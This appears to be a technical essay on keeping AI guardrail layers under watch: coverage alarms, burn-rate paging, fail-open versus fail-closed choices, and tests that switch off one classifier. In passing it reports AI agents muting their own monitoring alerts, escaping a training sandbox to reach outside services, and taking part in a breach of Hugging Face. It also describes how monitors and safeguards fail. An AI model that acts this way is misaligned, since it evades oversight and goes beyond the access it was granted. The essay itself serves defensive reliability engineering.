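A judge's behavior depends on more than its model version. In two runs recorded as Sonnet 4.6, the judge raised false alarms on 6 and 76 of the same 379 harmless actions. The instructions, the batch size and the way the judge received the cases all differed between the runs. A fingerprint should therefore include the instruction template and how the software batches and delivers requests. For an activation probe, it should also include the version of the main model.

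A matching fingerprint shows that the tested version produced the verdict. If the tested version had the wrong threshold, the fingerprint still matches. The fingerprint also cannot reveal requests that never reached the classifier.

### Alarms on missing data

All these signals depend on data arriving. For example, an alarm may be set to go off when coverage falls below 99%. If the program that calculates coverage crashes, the alarm has no value to check, and in many setups it does not go off. The dashboard may keep showing the last good value.

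To detect missing data, every source has to report on a schedule, and the monitor raises an alert when a report doesn't arrive. A route with no traffic should report zero requests so that the monitor can distinguish it from a broken one. Each report also needs the time of measurement, because a stuck program may keep sending the same old number.

The monitor can detect a missing report only from a route on its list, so the list must include every route. It should come from the gateway. A list built from the routes that already send verdicts will leave out any route that nobody connected to the guardrail layer, and the alarm will not go off for the traffic that most needs checking.

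The monitor can also crash. Operators can detect this with a heartbeat, a message that the monitor sends every minute to a separate service on other machines. If the messages stop, the service alerts them. A heartbeat might not reveal that someone had muted the monitor's alerts, as one of OpenAI's agents did in October, because the monitor could still send its heartbeat on time.

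## From alarm to page to response

A health monitor produces more odd readings than anyone can investigate at once, so the operator needs a rule for when to page an engineer. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in its books on running large online services, recommends paging only for urgent faults and filing tickets for those that can wait until the next working day.

A service level objective (SLO) is a target for the share of requests that must succeed over a set period. For a guardrail layer, the operator might aim for a valid verdict on 99.9% of a route's requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the operator will tolerate in that period.

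### Burn rates

The burn rate measures how fast a fault uses up the budget:

burn rate = share of requests without a verdict / share that the objective allows

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. In a total outage, the burn rate is 100% / 0.1% = 1,000, and the budget runs out in 43 minutes.

Google recommends a page when a fault uses 2% of the 30-day budget within one hour. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, part of the manual for a monitoring product, gives the formula that turns this into a burn rate. Thirty days have 720 hours, so the threshold is

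720 × 0.02 / 1 = 14.4

If 0.1% of requests are allowed to have no verdict, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% of the past hour's requests had none. If traffic is steady and all earlier requests had verdicts, a total outage reaches that level in 1.44% of an hour, or about 52 seconds. The page arrives a little later because monitoring systems collect data at intervals.

Google also requires the burn rate over the last five minutes to be above 14.4. This hardly affects when the alert starts, but it makes the alert stop about five minutes after the repair. With the one-hour condition alone, the alert would continue for almost an hour after a total outage ended, so the engineer couldn't use it to tell whether the repair had worked.

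Simpler rules do worse. An operator could raise an alert whenever more than 0.1% of the last ten minutes' requests had no verdict, but Google calculates that this could produce 144 alerts a day on a service that still meets its objective. Waiting until a problem has lasted for some time reduces needless alerts, but it delays the alert for a total outage as much as for a trivial one. It can also miss a classifier that keeps crashing and restarting. If a problem must last ten minutes to trigger an alert and the classifier is down for five minutes out of every ten, the timer resets each time and the alert never goes off, although each crash uses almost 12% of the month's budget.

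For slower faults, Google recommends paging at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, and opening a ticket at a burn rate of 3 over one day or 1 over three days. Each rule also has its own shorter window. The table applies all the rules to a layer with a 99.9% objective, again assuming steady traffic and full coverage beforehand.

| Share of requests without a verdict | Burn rate | First alert |
|---|---|---|
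| 100% | 1,000 | Page after 52 seconds |
| 10% (one server in ten has lost its classifier) | 100 | Page after 9 minutes |
| 2% | 20 | Page after 43 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | Page after 3.6 hours |
| 0.5% | 5 | Ticket after 14 hours |
| 0.2% | 2 | Ticket after 36 hours |
| 0.05% | 0.5 | None |

A total outage can trigger several of these rules one after another, so the monitoring software should merge the resulting alerts. It should merge only alerts from the same layer and route, or the alert for a failed input classifier could hide the alert for a failed output classifier.

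### A separate objective for each route

Suppose a route carries 0.5% of a service's traffic and has no protection. If the operator has a single objective for the whole service, coverage is 99.5% and the burn rate is 5, which causes a ticket but never a page, however long the gap lasts. A route with 0.05% of the traffic wouldn't cause even a ticket. If each route has its own objective, either one would have a burn rate of 1,000 and cause a page in under a minute.

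The contractor platforms in Anthropic's eleven-month gap handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. On a service with more than 400 million requests a day, a route that size would be too small to trigger any of Google's alerts if they were set on a service-wide objective.

Separate objectives can share the same alerting rule. Google strongly advises against choosing windows and burn rates for each service individually, because nobody can keep track of them all. It sorts requests into a few classes and gives each class one target. An operator with ten routes and three layers would calculate 30 coverage ratios and could apply the same rule to all of them.

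Routes with little traffic cause false alarms. On a route with ten requests an hour, a single timeout leaves 10% of the hour's requests without a verdict. That is a burn rate of 100 (Google's chapter gives 1,000, apparently a slip) and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. Google suggests combining small services for monitoring, but acknowledges that a complete failure of one of them may then go unnoticed for longer, which makes this approach especially unsuitable for guardrail layers.

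Google's other suggestion, artificial traffic, works better here, and synthetic probes already provide it. The probes need their own alert, separate from the coverage ratio. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real users. If a small route gets 60 probes and ten real requests an hour, and all ten real requests skip the classifier, a combined ratio would show 86% coverage and look like a partial fault.

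An objective can also be too low for the page to work. Below about 93%, even a total outage can't reach the burn rate of 14.4 that triggers the page. At 90%, for example, the burn rate peaks at 10. This matters for offline monitors that read only a sample of the traffic. If a monitor reads a quarter of all tool calls by design, the operator should set the objective as a share of the calls selected for review, where 99.9% is a reasonable target.

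At the other extreme, a total outage uses up the monthly budget of a 99.999% objective in 26 seconds, before most monitoring systems would detect it. Google therefore releases each change to 1% of users first, so that a total outage for those users would take 43 minutes to use up the budget.

Error budgets come from services where one failed request is about as bad as another, which is a poor assumption for guardrails. With ten million requests a day, a 99.9% objective allows 10,000 requests to go without a verdict every day, indefinitely. Very few of those will be harmful if they are random timeouts, but if they all come from one wrongly exempted customer, the classifier checks none of that customer's requests and the objective is still met. The operator should therefore break down requests without verdicts by customer, length and topic, even while the total stays within budget.

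### Who gets the page

The page should go to someone who can both repair the layer and decide what the service does in the meantime. One person may not be able to do both, since the engineers who run the servers can restart a classifier but may need a safety team's permission to close a route. It is much better to settle who can close a route before an outage than during one. A written rule could let the on-call engineer close any route whose biology classifier is down, without asking permission.

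Paging software usually repeats the call until the engineer acknowledges it. If nobody does within, say, five minutes, the software escalates the page by calling a second engineer and then a manager. Acknowledging a page typically stops the calls, but it means only that a person has seen the page. A second timer should therefore keep running until coverage recovers, and escalate the page again if recovery takes too long.

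Signs of trouble that look minor at first also have to reach the people in charge. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled its July incident did not know the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI might have responded earlier if the May observation had reached those leaders. For guardrail layers, one shared record of all alerts, pages and tickets for each route would make such connections easier to find.

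Alerts must still work when the guardrail layer fails. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists as one of its lessons that prevention, detection and mitigation controls must be independent. The alerting path therefore needs its own servers, network connection and login system. It should not use the company's own AI models to choose which alerts trigger a page, unless it sends the page anyway when the model doesn't respond.

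A failure in a shared dependency can affect many services at once. BTW Media describes an OpenAI outage whose incident record listed 18 affected components across the API, ChatGPT and Codex. The outlet points out that these components did not necessarily fail equally. OpenAI had to work with an outside infrastructure provider on the fix, and a paging system that relied on that provider could have gone down at the same time as the products it was monitoring.

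Independence has to cover permissions too. The agents Ghaffary described could change their own monitoring. An account that can edit a classifier's settings should not be able to mute that classifier's alerts.

### Responses to a missing verdict

While engineers work on the repair, requests keep arriving and the service has to do something with each of them.

| Response | Effect on users | Main weakness |
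|---|---|---|
| Fail open | None | Harmful requests face one fewer layer |
| Fail closed | No answers | A fault in one classifier stops the whole route |
| Backup classifier | Perhaps slower answers | It may share the fault, and it needs spare capacity |
| Safer or older model | Less capable answers | It needs enough capacity for all the traffic moved to it |
| Restrict high-risk topics | Refusals on a few subjects | Something else has to recognise those subjects |
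| Roll back | A short disruption | It helps only if a recent change caused the fault |

An operator can limit restrictions to high-risk topics such as biology, but the classifier that recognises biology questions may be the one that is down. The operator then needs a cruder substitute, such as a list of technical terms, which will also block questions from biology students. In a cascade whose strong classifier has failed, the service can refuse everything the first stage escalates and answer the rest.

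A backup classifier helps when a server crashes, but not when both classifiers read the same bad configuration file. It may also be somewhat worse than the main one, which is acceptable for an hour. Moving traffic to an older, safer model removes the need for a backup classifier, and Anthropic already does this with individual requests that its Fable classifiers block. Moving a whole route is a much larger step, because the older model suddenly has to handle all of its traffic.

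Rolling back is often the quickest repair when coverage drops just after a release. Engineers who restore an older model must also restore its activation probe. Rolling back doesn't fix a route that never had a classifier.

### The case for failing open and for failing closed

Nearly all requests are harmless, so failing closed mostly hurts innocent users. If a classifier times out on 0.1% of requests, failing closed refuses those requests and catches almost nothing harmful. That adds about a quarter as many refusals as Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added on real traffic. In a total outage, failing closed stops the whole route. Some users may depend on it for urgent work, and staff under pressure to restore service might switch the layer off, which would be worse than a brief lapse in screening.

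Failing open also leaves the other layers in place. The service can save the requests that went through without a verdict and run the classifier on them after the repair. The operator then learns who received a harmful answer, but can't take it back.

The argument for failing closed is that a user who gets an error can try again later, but nobody can withdraw dangerous instructions once someone has read them. If the system fails open, the remaining layers may not help much against a determined person, since the model without classifiers refused few jailbreaks in Anthropic's test. When it fails closed, users' complaints also reveal the outage, which limits the damage even if every alarm fails.

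Failing closed works only when the software requires a verdict and doesn't get one. Because of the exemption flag, Anthropic's software required no verdict for the contractor platforms. To fail closed in such a case, the gateway has to require either a verdict or a valid, current exemption for every request.

The severity of the worst realistic outcome should weigh most in choosing between failing open and failing closed. For biological weapons, where one success could kill a great many people, failing closed is the better default even if it interrupts a lot of service. For insults and crude jokes, failing open is usually fine. Strong remaining layers, a fast on-call team and users who would suffer from an interruption are all reasons to fail open, while a route that gives anonymous users a highly capable model should lean towards failing closed. The choice also depends on how much harm an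 hour of outage would let through, which varies with the traffic and with what the other layers miss.

The operator can fail open in some cases and fail closed in others. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety*, the manual for a gateway product that connects to Microsoft's safety classifiers, describes separate error settings for requests and answers. An operator could fail open when the input classifier is down, since the output classifier still checks the answer, and fail closed when the output classifier is down. Failing open on input is riskier for questions whose answers look harmless on their own. The choice can also depend on how long the failure lasts. The service could let requests through during isolated timeouts but refuse them once the burn rate is high enough to trigger a page.

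### Azure OpenAI fails open

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, has a content filter that checks both prompts and answers. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated that if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering." The response has the success code 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the response's filter results, with the message that the contents are not filtered.

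Microsoft tells developers to check for that entry, but the check is easy to forget because a missing filter doesn't break the app. A blocked prompt returns a code 400 error, which does break the app until the developer handles it. A developer who tests an app with a harmful prompt will see the block and may reasonably conclude that the filter is working, without writing the check that would detect when it isn't.

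Microsoft's design lets the customer choose whether to fail open or closed. An app that finds the error entry can fail closed by discarding the answer. If Microsoft refused the request instead, a customer who preferred to fail open would have no answer to show. Leaving the choice to the customer makes sense for the filter's four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), where the customer generally wants to protect its own users. A homework app for children would discard unfiltered answers, while a tool for crime novelists might keep them. Customers can also use the error entries to calculate their own coverage ratio for the filter and page their own engineers.

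It makes much less sense when the danger comes from the customer. Someone who uses the API directly to plan an attack will not discard an answer because a filter was down. Microsoft separately monitors the service for signs of abuse, which could catch some of these people later, but does not describe that monitoring as a substitute for a failed filter.

Streamed responses are even harder to handle. In Microsoft's example of a missing filter, the call returns the whole answer at once, so the app can inspect it before showing anything. An app that shows text as it arrives may find the error after the user has read part of the answer. To fail closed reliably, it would have to hold the text back until it had confirmed that the filter ran.

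### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a restricted training environment reached an outside service it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI's alarm worked but its automatic stop did not. Containment failed during training and no guardrail layer on a public route was down, but the sequence from alarm to response was the same as for a classifier outage. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* both give times from OpenAI's incident report.

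| Time since the agent reached the service | Event |
|---|---|
| About 15 minutes | The monitoring system raises an alert |
| About 18 minutes | A person acknowledges it and starts to review the case |
| Not reported | The automatic stop fails |
| Roughly 2.5 to 2.8 hours | A person stops the run manually |

The last row gives a range because the accounts differ slightly. TechSpot counts two and a half hours from the acknowledgement, while Mediafax could be counting from the start.

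Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to learn of the Hugging Face breach. The alert came after 15 minutes, sooner than the company's target, which Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* gives as about 30 minutes. But by TechSpot's count, almost nine tenths of the time the agent ran came after a person had acknowledged the alert. If the alert had come after one minute, the agent would still have run for more than two and a half hours.

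Neither account explains why the automatic stop failed or why the manual one took so long. The reviewer may have assumed that the run had already stopped, or may not have had the authority to stop it. Mediafax also describes two mistakes in similar cases that OpenAI found afterwards. In some, reviews took an agent's failure to obtain the information it was seeking as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed, although its requests had reached outside services. The monitor also rated some cases as less severe than OpenAI expected. Either mistake could lead a reviewer to act less urgently, but Mediafax does not say that either one caused the delay on 20 September.

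OpenAI began revising its response procedures and added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the same kind of access. It also paused training of its most capable models, the second such pause after the Hugging Face attack. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security upgrades OpenAI made after that attack had proved insufficient.

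An alert and an automatic stop are separate pieces of software, and one can work without the other. According to *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's instructions for outside developers, setting up a webhook (an automatic message to the developer's own system) to receive alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. The monitor can block an agent's further steps for some types of request but can only raise an alert for others, and it does not cover requests sent through the older Chat Completions interface. A developer who receives a test alert could easily believe that automatic stopping is active too.

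The automatic response therefore needs testing as much as the alarm does. OpenAI could start a harmless training run, trigger a real alert and check that the run ends. For a guardrail layer, engineers can set aside a small live route, make its classifier stop returning verdicts and see whether the gateway refuses requests or switches to the backup as planned. They should confirm the result from the outside, by sending a request or looking for network traffic, because on 20 September a "stop sent" log entry would have looked the same whether or not the run had stopped.

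A rehearsal should also include a failed automatic response. The page could show whether the stop has taken effect, and if it hasn't within a minute, the software could call a second person and give both people the manual command. Someone who has never used that command should try it during the rehearsal. The operator can exercise a backup classifier continuously by sending it 1% of normal traffic, and the backup's own coverage ratio will then show whether it is ready to take over.

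## Tests that turn one classifier off

A switch-off test checks before a release whether the remaining guardrail layers still block harmful probes when one layer is down. It disables that layer in a test copy of the service and sends a probe set through the copy. The test runs automatically in CI, and a failure stops the release.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind. None of 5,000 attacks caused a leak with all the defences on, but 23 (about 0.5%) did with the output filter off. The worst leak had a severity score of only 0.1. The other defences made up for most of the loss. Before running such a test, an operator would have to decide whether a 0.5% leak rate is acceptable.

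### The procedure

```
build the full stack in an isolated environment
run the probe set with every layer on
fail the build if the results break the normal limits

for each layer L:
    for each way W of disabling L:
        disable L in way W
        for each probe:
            send the probe through the gateway
            record every layer's verdict and what the user would receive
        if the tested version of L gave any verdict:
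            fail the build          # L was still on
        if too many harmful probes got an answer, given L and W,
           or the stack blocked too many harmless ones, given L and W:
            fail the build
        switch L back on
```

The test copy should have the same software and settings as production but no connection to real users or outside systems, because it runs with a safeguard missing. Isolation matters most for models that can use tools. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluations behind Anthropic's July incidents. A simulator can replace the tools. When Anthropic tested a model it had trained to misbehave, another language model simulated the result of every tool call.

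The test also has to confirm that the layer was off. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, recommends checking separately whether the faulty code ran and whether it had a visible effect. Engineers can replace the classifier with a stub, a small program that returns a prepared response. The stub should receive a call for every probe that reaches that layer. If it receives none, the gateway may be using stored verdicts, a backup classifier or the real one.

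Tests need to record each layer's verdict separately from what the user receives, because the gateway may fail to act on a correct verdict. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reproduced such a fault in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework for adding safeguards to AI applications. A rule filter correctly reported a match, but the framework let the text through because nobody had connected that result to the decision to block.

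Liao confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of software projects where information failed to reach a safety check or the check's result failed to reach the decision. He chose cases he could reproduce reliably, so they don't show how common the problem is. In some, developers had added a new kind of input, such as images or a new API field, that an existing check did not read. A switch-off test should therefore send probes in every format the route accepts, with the harmful content only in the part under test.

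### Four ways to disable a layer

The code that a test exercises depends on how it disables the layer.

| Way to disable the layer | What the gateway receives | What the test exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | "Allow" for every probe | The remaining layers |
| Error | An error message or a failed connection | The code that fails open, fails closed or calls a backup |
| Timeout | No verdict within the time limit | The timer, any retries and the fallback code |
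| Wrong version | Verdicts from an old classifier or threshold | The version check, then the remaining layers if the check misses it |

Always-allow is the most direct test of the remaining layers. If a layer fails closed, an error in it should make the gateway refuse every probe, including harmless ones. The score on harmful probes would then be perfect even if none of the other layers worked, so the limits in the pseudocode depend on both the layer and how it is disabled.

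The error test checks the fallback code. In the cascade example from earlier, the software filled in 0 for a missing score and let through an answer that the activation probe alone would have blocked. An error test would find this fault, which a normal test would miss because it appears only when the strong classifier fails to return a score.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) describes an experiment with agents' tools in which every injected failure returned the success code 200 with an empty or incomplete result. If a classifier failed this way, a gateway that only checked the reply for the word "block" would let the request through. The error test should therefore include empty and malformed replies as well as failed connections.

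In timeout tests, the stub should sometimes respond late instead of never. A late "block" may arrive after the gateway has started to show the answer, and the software needs a rule for that case. Retries can also exceed a time limit elsewhere in the service, since three attempts at 300 milliseconds each take 900 milliseconds.

Real faults can also be intermittent. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) used permanent, transient and intermittent faults, based on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. Intermittent faults make results harder to compare, because two releases may fail on different probes by chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) avoids this by generating faults from fixed seeds, so the same schedule can run again. A CI test can use the same method to make the classifier fail on the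 same probes in every release.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show how much the result can depend on the way a classifier is turned off. They studied BARBICAN, their group's own gateway for checking what passes between AI agents and outside tools. Its earlier stages settle clear cases and send borderline ones to a small classifier. On 25,000 prompts, switching off that classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway handled the prompts the classifier would have received. Keeping the classifier in place but making it always give the same verdict changed at most 152.

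The classifier had very little influence even before it was turned off. In the normal run, it classified 1,342 borderline prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked all but 12 of them. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier barely changed the results. These results come from one gateway, but the same pattern appeared in a simulation with public classifiers whenever the earlier stages passed on almost nothing but attacks.

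Most published tests of layered defences leave out information needed to interpret the results. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 such defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Sixteen were tested by removing or isolating parts to measure a layer's contribution, but only one of those tests was published with a full explanation of what happened to a removed part's inputs.

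If turning a layer off changes nothing, the other layers may be blocking the same inputs, or the layer may never have worked. An always-block test can help tell these apart. Engineers fix the layer's verdict at "block" and send harmless probes, which the gateway should refuse. If the gateway answers any of them, some of the layer's verdicts are not reaching its decision. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose a similar CI check, which replaces a stage's verdicts with constant or random ones and fails if the benchmark results don't change.

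### Four layers and 600 probes

Suppose a service has a rule filter, an input classifier, refusal training and an output classifier, and the probe set contains 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests.

| Layers off | Configurations | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 600 |
| One | 4 | 2,400 |
| Two | 6 | 3,600 |
| Total | 11 | 6,600 |

The basic switch-off test covers the first two rows, which require 5 configurations and 3,000 runs. Testing the six pairs matters because a common-cause failure can disable two layers at once.

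Testing all four ways of disabling a layer requires many more runs. Refusal training is part of the model and can't time out separately, so its only "off" setting replaces the model with a stand-in that never refuses. The other three layers have four "off" settings each. There are 14 configurations with at most one layer off, which take 8,400 runs. Turning off two layers at once adds another 60 configurations, for a total of 44,400 runs.

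If each run takes ten seconds and the test environment handles 20 at a time, the basic 3,000 runs take 25 minutes, which is acceptable for every change. The full 44,400 take a little over six hours, so they can run overnight.

Models don't always give the same answer, so a single run per probe may not be enough. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) repeated their tests three times and took the majority result in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*. A majority vote is risky for harmful probes, because a user who gets a dangerous answer one time in three can keep asking. Counting every harmful answer is safer. Three repeats of the full set would take 18.5 hours, so an operator with this much capacity might repeat only the harmful probes with one layer off.

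### Calculating the results from one run

The operator can replace all 6,600 runs in the table with 600 by running each probe once, with every layer recording its verdict but none of them blocking, and then calculating what would have happened without each layer. With layer L off, the stack would have blocked a probe if at least one other layer returned "block".

Red Hat's tutorial *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) tested a rule filter and a classifier separately on seven attacks and six harmless prompts. As a small example, combining their verdicts gives these results.

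| Layers on | Attacks blocked, out of 7 | Harmless prompts blocked, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 4 |
| Classifier only | 6 | 0 |
| Rule filter only | 3 | 4 |

On these prompts, the rule filter catches no attack that the classifier misses, and it causes all four false alarms. Red Hat warns that 13 prompts are too few for any meaningful conclusion, but the calculation is the same for 600 prompts.

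Using logged verdicts to work out what a classifier would block alone can go wrong when one layer's action determines whether another runs. NeMo Guardrails runs its input checks in sequence, and Red Hat suggests putting the rule filter first so that a match ends the check early. The log would then have no classifier verdict for the three attacks and four harmless prompts that the filter blocked. Anyone who counted those missing verdicts as "allow" would conclude that the classifier alone blocks three of the seven attacks, when it actually blocks six.

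In a cascade, calculating the effect of an activation probe outage from the log of a healthy run can dangerously overestimate how much the system would still block. The log contains the strong classifier's verdicts on everything the probe escalated, and leaving the probe's scores out of the calculation doesn't remove those verdicts. In a real outage, if the system treats missing scores as low, the strong classifier would block nothing because no traffic would reach it.

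The calculation also can't find a broken fallback, because the fallback code never ran. An operator can still use the calculation as a quick check on each change, then compare it with real switch-off runs at night. If the two disagree, one layer probably depends on another in a way the calculation missed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) similarly compares the number of harmless prompts refused when the safeguards' separate results are combined with the number the assembled stack refuses.

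### Refusals that hide a dead classifier

A test that counts only the harmful answers users receive can easily miss a classifier that is down. Suppose the model refuses 290 of the 300 harmful probes by itself and the test allows 15 harmful answers. The build passes even if both classifiers and the rule filter are down. The problem gets worse as refusal training improves, because the model refuses more of the probes by itself.

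Published experiments show the same effect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, two simple text filters blocked none of 100 harmless prompts, but each had a false-refusal rate of 8% because the model itself refused eight of them. In the prompt-injection study, the output filter alone also allowed no leaks, so with that filter on, all the other defences could have stopped working without changing the result.

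A layer may also have nothing to do during a test. *MutMem* (2026) tested several defences for the stored memory of AI agents, but one never acted because an earlier defence had already removed all the harmful entries, so the study draws no conclusion about how well the idle defence works.

A test can check an input classifier by reading its verdicts directly, without a model to generate answers. Red Hat's tutorial sends prompts to a NeMo Guardrails endpoint that returns the status of each check without generating an answer. An output classifier is harder to test because the test requires a harmful answer, and a well-trained model won't write one.

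Engineers can test the output classifier by replaying stored answers. They keep a collection of harmful and harmless answers, each with its question. During the test, a stand-in for the model sends each stored answer through the gateway one token at a time, at the speed of a real model. The output classifier should stop the harmful answers, and the test records how many tokens the user would have seen first. A replay would have revealed the error in Anthropic's earlier challenge that let text through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

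The stand-in also serves as the "off" setting for refusal training in the four-layer example. It never refuses, so if a harmful probe gets no answer, another layer must have blocked it.

A replay can't fully replace a live model. An activation probe needs the model's internal numbers, so the real model still has to process the stored text, though it doesn't have to generate it. Stored answers also go out of date as new models adopt a different style, so a classifier that does well on last year's answers might do poorly on this year's. A collection of harmful answers is itself dangerous, so it needs strict access controls. In tests about biological weapons, operators could use answers that the classifier should block but that would give an attacker little help.

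### Each change, every night and in production

Running every test on each change would delay engineers for hours, and they would soon look for ways to skip the tests. A sensible schedule runs the fastest tests first.

| When | Tests |
|---|---|
| Each change | All layers on, then each layer set to always allow, plus the replay and always-block tests |
| Each change to a layer or the gateway | Also the error and timeout tests for the affected layers |
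| Every night | All four ways, all pairs, every route and every request format |
| Before a new main model | The nightly tests, with answers in the new model's style |
| A few times a year | A drill in production |

Drills are still necessary because a test copy is never exactly like production. They can reveal a missing network permission or a backup classifier that is too slow under real load. They also test whether the right engineer gets the page.

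The method comes from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault to see how a system handles it. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) traces fault injection from early techniques that imitated hardware faults to tools such as Gremlin, which disrupts the messages between parts of an online service.

Netflix injected faults into its production systems and called the practice chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by Netflix engineers, describes several tools. Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines while customers are using the service, Chaos Kong simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud, and Failure Injection Testing makes requests between Netflix's services fail. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) describes another Netflix system, which diverts a small part of the live traffic and injects failures only there. *Automating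 chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains that Netflix later generated such experiments automatically because engineers otherwise find it hard to know whether their protections against failure will work.

*Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists five principles: stating a hypothesis about what the fault will do, basing the fault on real events, running the experiment in production, automating it, and keeping the side effects small. For guardrails, the last two conflict with running the experiment in production. Turning off a biology classifier for real users could let one of them receive a dangerous answer, whereas a Netflix experiment that goes wrong may interrupt a film.

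A drill that turns off a guardrail layer should use only the operator's own test accounts. If engineers want to see how a weakened stack handles real requests, they can send it copies of those requests and discard the answers. Users still get their answers from the healthy stack, but the operator pays to process each of these requests twice and needs permission to use the data.

The two kinds of test also define success differently. Netflix wants customers to keep watching when a less important service fails. A guardrail layer that fails open would pass by that standard, because users still get their answers, so a switch-off test has to check what those answers contain.

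Tests that turn one classifier off also derive from mutation testing, in which engineers make a small deliberate change to a program and check that at least one of its existing tests fails. If they all pass, the tests are too weak to detect the change. Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied this method to systems of several AI agents, with changes that included silently removing a restriction. The best ordinary set of tests detected 72% of the faults when Kahani and Bagherzadeh looked for changes in how the agents worked together, but only 56% when they looked for forbidden tool calls.

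Each switch-off run can also test the health monitor, much as mutation testing checks whether a test suite catches deliberate faults. While a layer is off, the monitor in the test environment should raise an alarm. If the remaining layers block every harmful probe but no alarm goes off, users are protected but the operator does not know that a layer is down. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project that deliberately recreated failures to confirm that its checks would fail. The person running the project explained, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Some of the project's backup monitors had been checking intermediate steps without establishing that a usable backup existed.

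### Off-switches left on

An off-switch built for tests can cause an outage if someone leaves it active in production. Anthropic's internal-use flag shows how long an exemption can stay in place unnoticed, although, as far as anyone has reported, it was not part of a switch-off test.

The best remedy is to leave any switch that turns off a classifier out of the production build. Engineers can instead create the fault outside the gateway by sending its classifier calls to a stub, which lets the operator test the same software it releases. The fault injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* similarly intercepts tool calls without changing the agent.

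Someone could still copy the test setting for the classifier's address into production. The stub should therefore run on a network that production can't reach, and the production gateway should reject any verdict that lacks the fingerprint of an approved release.

This doesn't work for every layer. An activation probe usually runs inside the same program as the main model, so there is no call between them to intercept. Testing it may require a special build with a switch, so the tested software differs slightly from the released software. The operator should also run the normal probe set on the production build, and try the switch there to confirm that it does nothing.

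A switch that has to exist in production should expire. An engineer might get permission to disable a layer on one named account for two hours, after which the gateway turns the layer back on. The time limit has to apply to the permission, because limiting each flag's lifetime would achieve nothing if software attaches a new flag to every request, as it may have done on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

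The third remedy is an audit by a separate system, which should record who used the switch, on which route and for how many requests, and page someone if the use doesn't match a scheduled test. The switch must not affect this record, unlike Anthropic's flag, which turned off the logging.

These remedies are worth having even without switch-off tests, because many operators need exemptions for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, reduces cyber safeguards for outside evaluators and some early-access partners so that they can measure its models' capabilities and do defensive work. Switch-off tests add some risk to what such an operator already carries, but an operator with no exemptions takes on a new risk, so it has more reason to insist on a stub outside the production software.

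### What laboratories have published

No AI laboratory appears to have published switch-off tests of its production guardrail layers, though some may run them privately. Sharma and colleagues made a related comparison of refusals with and without classifiers, but they measured how much the classifiers helped against jailbreaks, not whether each new release could still work without one of them.

Anthropic's August post on its security changes describes a related practice, automatically reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. This review does not involve disabling one guardrail layer to see whether the others still work.

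Switching off one classifier to test the rest of the system applies an ordinary software practice, chaos engineering, to guardrails. The practice is new even for AI agents in general. *ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, claimed to be the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate them, as far as its authors knew. Switch-off tests are likely to find faults in fallback code, since that code rarely runs otherwise, but there are no public figures on how many they find in a large AI service.

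Tests that turn one classifier off would not necessarily have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap. A test copy built from the chat app's settings would have passed, because the classifiers worked there. A copy built from the feedback platforms' settings, including the flag, should have failed in the first run, when every layer was supposed to be on.

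## Probe sets and what a passing test shows

A switch-off test can find a failure only if its probe set includes the kind of request that fails. A bad build can also pass by luck if the set is small.

### Building the set

The harm categories should come from the operator's own written policy. *GuardSet-X* (2025) criticises existing guardrail benchmarks for using ad hoc lists of risks and points out that the same category can mean different things in different fields. A question about lethal doses is routine on a service for hospital pharmacists but alarming in a homework app.

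Each category needs requests in every language the service supports, in both plain and disguised wording. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 guardrail models against changes such as typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. Plain requests are more useful for finding outages because a working classifier should block nearly all of them. If it misses one, something is probably broken, while a miss on a disguised request may be an ordinary weakness.

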